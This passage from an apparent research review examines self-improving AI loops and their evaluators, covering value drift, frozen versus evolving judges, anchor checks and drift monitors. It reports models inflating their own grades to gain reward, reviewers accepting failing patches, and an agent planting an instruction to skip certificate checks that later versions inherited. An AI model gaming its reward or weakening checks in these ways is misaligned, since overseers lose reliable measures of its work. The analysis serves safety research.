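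Other experiments suggest the same thing. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that two models inflated their own grades when those grades determined their reward, especially in summarising, where quality is hard to judge. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) traces the problem to rewards based on the model's own confidence, including its confidence in wrong answers.

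### Predicting how far a value moves

Values, unlike accuracy, usually have no right answer to compare with. In July 2026, a five-week research project measured how a value changes in such a loop. The experimenter first trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to tend either to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. The experimenter measured risk-seeking as the share of answers in which the model chose the risky gamble. For insecure code, the trained model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

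In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those two. The experimenter then measured the value again on prompts not used in training. The runs differed in who the judge was and where the answers came from.

Two quantities predict the movement. Spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' value scores. Agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. For gambling, it is 1 if the judge's preference rises exactly in step with risk, −1 if it falls in step with risk, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The rule is

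shift in the value ≈ spread × agreement

Animal breeders use a similar rule. They can't change a trait in a herd by selection if all the animals are alike in that trait, or if they choose animals without regard to it.

Over 367 rounds, the product explained 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the average of all six. The model's value then moved roughly to the average of the kept answers. Using this rule to predict one round gave an average error of 0.081, a modest improvement on the 0.128 from assuming no change. The improvement was much larger over whole runs. Using only measurements from the first round, the rule predicted the final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

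A small calculation shows how the same rule can make a value settle, drift or split. Let v be the share of risky answers. If each answer is simply risky or safe, the spread is about √(v(1 − v)), which is 0.5 when v is one half and 0 when all the answers are the same. The table follows v for four rounds under different assumptions about agreement:

| Agreement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | What happens later |
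|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.87 | reaches 1 in round 7 and stays |
| always 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | wanders if there is any noise |
| 0.7 − v | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.69 | settles at 0.7 |
| v − 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.55 | reaches 1 in round 11 |

In the top row, the value stops changing because the model no longer writes any safe answers for the judge to choose. The judge still prefers risky answers as strongly as before. In the bottom row, the judge favours whichever kind of answer is already more common. If the value started at 0.49 instead of 0.51, it would reach 0 in the same number of rounds.

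In the real runs, too, the values moved mostly in the first rounds and then levelled off. But a value that has levelled off may only be stuck. In one run whose answers had become nearly identical, the experimenter restored the spread by adding answers from the original model, and the value began to move again. In another run, the value had climbed almost to the top of the scale, and switching to a judge that always preferred the least risky answer reversed the climb. Each intervention was tried only once.

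Some runs that differed only in their random seed went in opposite directions. Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement. Agreement may change because training keeps changing the set of answers, and a judge's preferences may track risk closely in one set and hardly at all in another. The bottom row of the table shows how this could turn a tiny difference into a large one, although the experiment doesn't establish that agreement followed that pattern.

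Runs changed direction 1.20 times on average. When the experimenter simulated the rule with random errors in the measurements, the judge's choices and the training, the average was 1.22. Noise would therefore produce about as many reversals as the runs showed, so cycling isn't needed to explain them.

The experimenter lists several limits. The two models are small, the loops were short, and the models were trained only to imitate the kept answers. Other training methods might give different results. Risk preference and a model's description of its own coding habits are also narrow stand-ins for values.

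### When the judge learns to like what it sees

People who use a model may also come to prefer the kind of output it produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users choose among several outputs and tend to pick those that fit their preferences. The model trains on the chosen outputs, and the users' preferences then move part of the way towards its new average output.

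If the model trains on nothing else, the process can settle on any single output, with the model producing only that output and the users wanting only that. Wei and colleagues prove that an output with a big enough head start takes over completely, and in simple cases a tiny head start can be enough. Suppose there are two unrelated kinds of output, users choose from a very large number of candidates, and their preferences catch up fully each round. If the parameter for how sharply they choose is 1, a kind that starts at 51% reaches 89% after 10 rounds and 99% after 13.

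Mixing enough fixed reference data into the training set makes the update a contraction, so the system converges to the same state wherever it starts. The paper's bound on how sensitive retraining is to the current model guarantees a contraction only if reference data makes up more than five sixths of the training set, even when users hardly discriminate between outputs. With a sharpness of 1, the guarantee requires more than 99%. Less may well be enough in practice, since the bound covers the worst case.

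### One set of weights for writing and judging

Training one model to both write and judge can cause trouble even when its judgements don't determine its reward. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model on 311 short Python problems. They trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, and kept the original weights fixed.

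In the baseline, the model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed tests. In the second condition, it also used those programs to learn, with the same adapter, to pick the better of two programs and to repair one that had failed. Batjargal and Tomuro expected the extra skills to help. They tested the trained models on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 programming problems, and measured the KL divergence between each trained model and the original, which shows how far the probabilities of its outputs have moved.

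| | Original model | Tests only, round 5 | With judging and repair, round 5 | With judging and repair, round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, solved at first attempt | 79.6% | 79.6% | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Pass rate in training | | 67.2% | 65.7% | 69.6% |
| KL divergence from the original | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0822 | 0.0957 |
| Average length of training answers, in tokens | | about 180 | 95 | 86 |

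With judging and repair, the model had moved about 34 times as far from the original by round 5, despite a stronger penalty for moving. Its answers in training also got much shorter, from 185 tokens in the first round to 86 in the sixth, probably because choosing between two programs takes a single token, so learning to judge pulls the shared weights towards short outputs. The model didn't get better at repair, fixing 4 of 34 failed programs before training and 3 of 36 at the end.

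The difference on HumanEval comes from a handful of problems and a single random seed, so it's weak evidence of harm. The divergence is much clearer, and it was still growing when the run ended. But the second condition also involved more training steps, and no comparison used an equal number of steps. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest, but haven't tested, using one adapter for writing programs and another for judging and repair.

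This was a drift in behaviour, since the tests that set the reward never changed. The training pass rate kept rising, so someone who watched only that number would have seen steady improvement.

### Parts that fit only each other

Separate parts can also become too closely matched. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve a policy together with a skill bank, a collection of written instructions the policy reads while it works. The policy trains with the current bank, and a new version of the bank stays if it helps the current policy.

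If the final bank is the best of all the candidates for the final policy, and the candidates include every possible rewording, then no rewording can improve the score. We can't tell from this how much a rewording can lower the score. A policy that understood its instructions well might score equally well with all of them.

Feng and colleagues tested six combinations of four training methods and five benchmarks. They had another language model reword the skills without changing their meaning, remove steps or add irrelevant text, or replace the advice with bad advice. The worst of these changes lowered success rates by 5 to 13 percentage points, which removed 52% to 93% of the improvement from the skills.

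Rewording a skill bank without changing its advice could remove most of the bank's benefit. On simulated household tasks, a policy trained by a method called ReSkill succeeded 63.3% of the time without skills, 76.9% with its own bank, and 64.3% with the same advice in different words. Across all six combinations, rewording changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks, while two runs with the same bank differed on 6% to 8%.

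Feng and colleagues also tested earlier versions of each policy with the final bank. In five of the six combinations, at least one kind of change did more damage as training went on. They stopped each comparison at the policy's best checkpoint, so the results don't show whether the parts would have settled later.

The parts in Warga's example were similarly trapped, because each part's best response was to match the other. This kind of trap could also make a goal hard to correct. If a policy had adapted to one written set of principles, replacing them with better ones might lower its performance at first, and a test of immediate performance would reject the correction. This extrapolates from skills, which are instructions for doing tasks, to goals, but it would be fairly easy to test.

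### Has anyone seen values cycle?

None of these training experiments shows a value that repeatedly leaves and returns. The table gives the longest runs and how they ended, along with two runs from Stroganov's experiment, in which models rewrote their own system prompts:

| Experiment | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding Llama 3 in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | 4 rounds | judge improved, then got worse |
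| Zhou | 5 rounds | settled, with high approval and low accuracy |
| Risky gambles and insecure code | short, with forecasts up to 4 rounds ahead | mostly levelled off, sometimes in opposite directions |
| Batjargal and Tomuro | 6 rounds | drifted and was still moving |
| GPT-4o in Stroganov | 101 rounds | kept changing its wording |
| Gemini-3 Pro in Stroganov | 20 rounds | kept returning to the same personas |

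The Gemini run comes closest to a cycle. Each new persona began by criticising the last. The Weaver appeared in rounds 10, 14 and 19, and the Gardener replaced it in the next round each time, on the grounds that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. A persona based on resonance then replaced the Gardener in rounds 12 and 16. This resembles von Weizsäcker's anti-adaptive preferences, since each state looked worse once the model had adopted it. But only the wording of the prompts cycled, and no training took place.

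Many of the other models changed their stated values without cycling. In 22 of the 54 runs, a prompt had no words left for at least one core value (honesty, helpfulness, safety or acknowledging uncertainty) that an earlier version had included. Even so, final prompts by the same model shared more value words than those by different models (an average overlap of 0.59 versus 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1).

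The acceptance rule in these runs was very loose for some models. GPT-4o adopted 96% of the prompts it drafted, while Claude Opus 4.5 adopted 28%. In 631 notes and decisions from the runs that asked for improvement, no model considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance. Stroganov had GPT-5.1 blindly compare answers from before and after a change, with the old prompt as its system prompt. It preferred the old version's answers in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new version's in 3. GPT-5.1 would therefore have rejected several of the changes it had approved if it had used this fairer test.

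The training experiments are too short to rule out cycles. Six rounds can't reveal a cycle that takes 20, and if each stretch between changes lasted longer than the one before, as in Shapley's game, a cycling value might look settled even after 101 rounds. Most of the trained models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. A better test would train several copies of a larger model for at least a hundred rounds and measure the same values after every round, using a judge that takes no part in the training.

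## Freezing the evaluator and checking it against an outside standard

Many of the loops in the last section had no outside standard. A fixed evaluator gives the other parts a stable target, but it stops distinguishing good work from bad once the system has learned to satisfy it. An evaluator that changes can keep up with the system, but it may stop measuring what its designers intended. One compromise is to freeze the evaluator for a while, then replace it with a new version only if that version does better on a test the system can't change.

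### When a fixed evaluator stops helping

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared a frozen judge with one that kept learning. J-Zero trains three parts in turn: a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them, and a judge that scores the answers. The challenger gets a higher reward when the solver scores badly, so the tasks get harder. In the main experiment, the challenger and solver began as copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the judge was a separate 8-billion-parameter model.

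For the first three rounds, it made little difference whether the judge was frozen. After that, the solver with the frozen judge stopped improving, while the other solver continued to improve through round ten. These are their final average benchmark scores:

| | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Judge trained too | 54.38 | 20.81 |

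The frozen judge still produced 82% of the improvement on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so a fixed evaluator can be useful for some time before the system outgrows it.

Chu and colleagues trained the learning judge on labeled pairs of answers rather than on its own verdicts. They assumed that how each answer was produced determined which was better, so the quality of the labels depended on the other parts of the system. In some pairs, they preferred the solver's answer to the challenger's, because the challenger trains only to write tasks. In others, they preferred an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks over the solver's direct answer. When they checked the labels with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, it agreed with the first kind 87.9% of the time at the start and about 66% later. It agreed with the second kind only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so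 most of those labels were probably wrong, but agreement later reached 70% to 80%.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains why a fixed evaluator loses its usefulness. If training moves a small amount of probability from one answer to another, the average score changes by that amount times the difference between the two answers' scores, so it doesn't change when both score the same. A policy's answers become more alike as it improves, and broad criteria such as staying on topic no longer separate them. In one example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane. Both scored 15 points under criteria from an untrained model, but under criteria from a trained model the better answer scored 53 and the other 24.

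In the DynamicRubric system, a generator writes new yes-or-no criteria after seeing the policy's answers, and a frozen model applies them. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained this way had a win rate of 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 58.5% using criteria that a 235-billion-parameter model had written in advance. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because only the smaller generator had been trained to write criteria. In a second round of training, which gives better evidence, the policy improved more on all four benchmarks with a generator updated on its current answers than with the previous generator.

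Criteria that separate answers can still rank them in the wrong order. The generator's reward for a criterion is proportional to v(1 − v), where v is the share of answers that pass, so the reward is highest when half of them pass. Swapping every yes and no would reverse the ranking without changing this reward. The generator therefore also trains on a fixed set of ranked answers. Its average accuracy on six preference benchmarks was 58.1% with both kinds of training, 56.9% without the ranked answers and 52.7% with the ranked answers alone. The ranked answers may have added so little because the generator's instructions already require "yes" to mean that an answer is good.

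### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluator

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which coding agents evolve alongside their reviewer, combines frozen periods with an outside test. It keeps an archive of workspaces, each containing agents that do tasks, an evaluator, and a meta-agent that can edit the workspace's code. Iacob and colleagues call each frozen period an epoch. The process works as follows:

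1. The system freezes the current evaluator.
2. Meta-agents make edited copies of promising workspaces, and the frozen evaluator grades the work of the agents in them.
3. The edited copies also contain new versions of the evaluator. The system scores these challengers on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
4. At a checkpoint, the evaluator with the highest anchor score takes over. A tie leaves the current one in place.
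5. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every record that depended on the old one and recalculates its rankings. It keeps other records, such as the results of software tests.

The anchor score is a cautious estimate of an evaluator's success rate, the 5th percentile of the rates that are plausible given its results so far. An evaluator that has judged five out of five examples correctly scores about 0.61, while one that has judged 80 out of 100 correctly scores about 0.73. A challenger is therefore less likely to take over because of a few lucky results.

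Erasing records prevents the system from mixing verdicts based on different standards. When Iacob and colleagues switched this step off, outdated verdicts piled up, the evaluator stopped changing, and the search kept returning to the same workspaces.

Checkpoints come after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This schedule keeps the total number of re-scored records below twice the number of evaluations. It also makes each frozen period longer than the last, so a long stretch without a change isn't evidence of settling, as with the growing runs in Shapley's game.

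Agents have a fixed target and comparable scores within an epoch, but scores from different epochs may not be comparable. Coders can always be compared by running tests, but paper writing has no such benchmark, so the search can identify the best writer only by the standards of one epoch's reviewer.

### What changing the evaluator achieved

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best coder from their system solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for the coder from the fixed-evaluator search. There were only 28 held-out tasks, so the coders differed by two tasks.

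The reviewer's verdicts may not explain even that difference. The system generated its best coder after the third of 11 reviewer replacements, and the reviewers up to that point approved nearly every patch, whether or not it worked. Attempts to improve the reviewer may instead have improved the coder directly, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected code that the two shared, or changed both.

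In paper writing, a panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the system's best writer, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search. One of the reviewers had evolved in the same search as the winning writer. Without that reviewer, the averages are 43.7% and 25.7%, so it doesn't account for the gap. But no human reviewers read the papers, and automated reviewers may share the same weaknesses.

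In another experiment, a reviewer that was never replaced ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although it agreed with human decisions on only 78% of the anchor papers. Because every paper passed, the score could no longer guide improvement. With the full procedure, the final reviewer accepted about 90% of its writer's papers and agreed with about 95% (±10 percentage points) of the human decisions.

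The results for mathematical proofs are less clear. The system's best grader gave the same grade as human graders on 67.3% of proofs, compared with 65.7% for a search with a fixed evaluator, and the uncertainty is much larger than the difference. The best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator search and 4.07 for a pipeline designed by people. If we leave out the grader that evolved with the prover, these averages become 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08. The improvement over the fixed-evaluator search also took about four times as much computation. When the amounts of computation were more similar, the two searches scored the same.

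### What the anchor guarantees

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the anchor, and suppose that every estimate of such a score is off by at most η. The system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, so

Q(new) ≥ estimate(new) − η ≥ estimate(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

One replacement can therefore lower the true anchor score by at most 2η. If η is 0.02, an evaluator with a true score of 0.80 could have an estimate of 0.78. A challenger with a true score of 0.761 could have an estimate of 0.781 and replace it, lowering the true score by 0.039.

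The effect of repeated replacements depends on whether the system keeps its estimates. If it estimates every score afresh at each checkpoint, estimation errors can make it choose a worse evaluator each time. After K replacements the loss can reach 2Kη, which is 0.4 for ten replacements when η is 0.02. Two evaluators with nearly equal scores could also keep replacing each other.

If each evaluator keeps the estimate it first received, every replacement must have a higher estimate than the one before. After any number of replacements,

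Q(last) ≥ estimate(last) − η ≥ estimate(first) − η ≥ Q(first) − 2η

The total loss is then at most 2η, and no evaluator can return after being replaced. The same argument showed that the value settles when all parts share one measure, and here the stored estimates serve as that measure. If the scores are exact and the anchor has N equally weighted examples, each replacement raises the score by at least 1/N, so there can be at most N replacements.

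The Red Queen Gödel Machine falls between these two cases. It keeps its anchor results but adds to them, so its estimates can still change as they become more accurate. The doubling schedule also limits K. A run of 12,288 evaluations, the budget in most of the main experiments, has at most 14 checkpoints, and a run twice as long has only one more.

### What the anchor leaves open

This guarantee covers only the anchor score. A new evaluator that scores better on the fixed examples may judge everything else differently, and the anchor places no limit on those differences.

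The DeepSWE reviewers show how large the gap can be. Iacob and colleagues compared each reviewer's verdicts during the search with the results of running the patches. These are three of the reviewers:

| Anchor score | Working patches accepted | Failing patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 0.36 | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.48 (final reviewer) | 35.0% | 20.8% |

The reviewer that scored 0.36 on the anchor, compared with 0.22 for the other, still accepted working and failing patches at the same rate in use. The reviewers judged different patches, and few of those patches failed, so small differences between the reviewers mean little. The final reviewer was clearly better, but much of the change was that it was stricter. On 337 patches that it and earlier reviewers had both judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%, and 47% of the working ones, down from 89%.

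Checking an evaluator against human work may also reveal little about how well it judges machine-written work. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that each displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at about the same rate, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the best reviewer before this change.

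This remedy assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, although no person had read them. It also makes a quarter of the reviewer's score depend on a collection that changes. If changing the collection can shift any evaluator's score by up to δ, each replacement can lose 2η + δ, measured by the standard used at the time. These losses can add up even if every estimate is exact.

Some harmful changes also survive a return to good tests, since a test can reject a change only if it detects the harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on agents that could rewrite their own improvement procedure. Tasks in a poisoned benchmark used untrusted security certificates, so the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction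 and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

### Measuring distance from the start

An anchor checks whether an evaluator still gives the right answers. *SAHOO* instead measures how far a system's outputs have moved from its first ones. In its experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model repeatedly revised its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles each. The goal-drift index compares the current answer with the original in four ways:

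index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The distribution term tracks how a series of recent answers has shifted, and the structure term covers features such as length and layout. People labelled each answer in a small calibration set by whether it had drifted substantially. The method then used the weights that best separated the two groups and the threshold that best balanced missed drift against false alarms. The threshold was 0.44 for all three kinds of task.

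The process stops as soon as one of these things happens:

- the index passes its threshold;
- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row;
- the estimated risk of losing earlier gains passes a calibrated limit;
- an answer satisfies none of its required constraints, such as being valid code;
- the process reaches the maximum number of cycles.

Measuring from the first version is an advantage. In the earlier example where a goal moved by 0.05 at each step, a monitor measuring from the start with a limit of 0.3 would have stopped the process at the seventh step.

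Quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness, and the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.36. On one task, the model kept alternating between better and worse answers, apparently because it was switching between two methods. That task accounted for 117 of the 170 recorded losses of quality. There was no comparison run without the safeguards, so these results don't establish that the safeguards reduced drift. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the number of calibration tasks (6 and 18) and for the share of tasks that converged (27.5% and 91.5%).

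The index may also be a poor measure of goals. When a model corrects a wrong answer, the index counts the change as drift. Yet even a complete reversal of meaning adds at most 0.38 through the meaning term, so it can't stop the process unless another term rises too. Staying close to the first version also doesn't prevent bad goals if that version already had them.

### Testing a new rule by a standard it can't change

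Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its own criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the system measures rather than better performance. The same problem arises when a system revises the rule by which it makes changes. To find out whether the new rule is better, they want developers to let the old and new rules each produce further updates under comparable conditions, then judge the resulting systems by the same external criteria.

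Suppose a coding agent changes how it chooses examples for its own training. If the new rule also decides which programming tests count, the agent could improve its score by dropping the hard ones. If the tests are fixed and the old and new rules get the same budget, a higher score is much better evidence of progress.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine partly meets this requirement. Its meta-agents can edit the agents, the evaluators and their own instructions, but not the scoring code or the labelled examples. SAHOO's comparison with the first answers is similarly independent, as long as the model can't alter the stored answers, the weights or the threshold.

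### Can a system overfit its anchor?

If a system compares enough evaluators on the same fixed examples, some will score well by luck. Suppose each of 100 evaluators is truly 80% accurate, their errors are independent, and the anchor has 100 examples. An evaluator's measured accuracy will typically be off by 4 percentage points, but the best of the 100 will appear to be about 90% accurate. A somewhat less accurate evaluator could also get the top score by luck. The guarantee about the anchor score would still hold, but the score would be a weaker guide to how the evaluator judges new work.

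Iacob and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting each dataset into training, validation and test sets. The meta-agents may see training results when they edit code. Validation results determine which evaluator takes over, and the meta-agents never see them, so they can't simply write the answers into an evaluator. The search never uses the test set, so test scores give a fair measure of the final result. For DeepSWE, all tasks from one software repository go into the same set, so an agent can't benefit from having seen the code before.

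These splits prevent direct copying, but if the system compares many evaluators on the validation set, it can still select ones that score well by chance. The test set can reveal this afterwards. But if developers use the test results to decide which system to keep improving, the test set gradually becomes another validation set.

A process that runs for years would need new examples. In WeChat's search service, which uses a model trained with DynamicRubric, the developers refresh the ranked answers so that the evaluator can follow changing objectives. But each refresh also changes the standard and has its own δ. If the new examples come from the same source and the same people label them in the same way, δ should be mostly sampling error. If the labellers' views have changed, perhaps because they have come to like the system's outputs, the refresh can introduce drift through the anchor.

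Developers could detect some of this by keeping the first evaluator and scoring it on every new set of examples. If the current evaluator beats the first one on the old examples but not on the new ones, it has probably overfitted. If the first evaluator also does much worse on the new set, the tasks or the labelling standard have probably changed, and people would need to decide whether they want the change.
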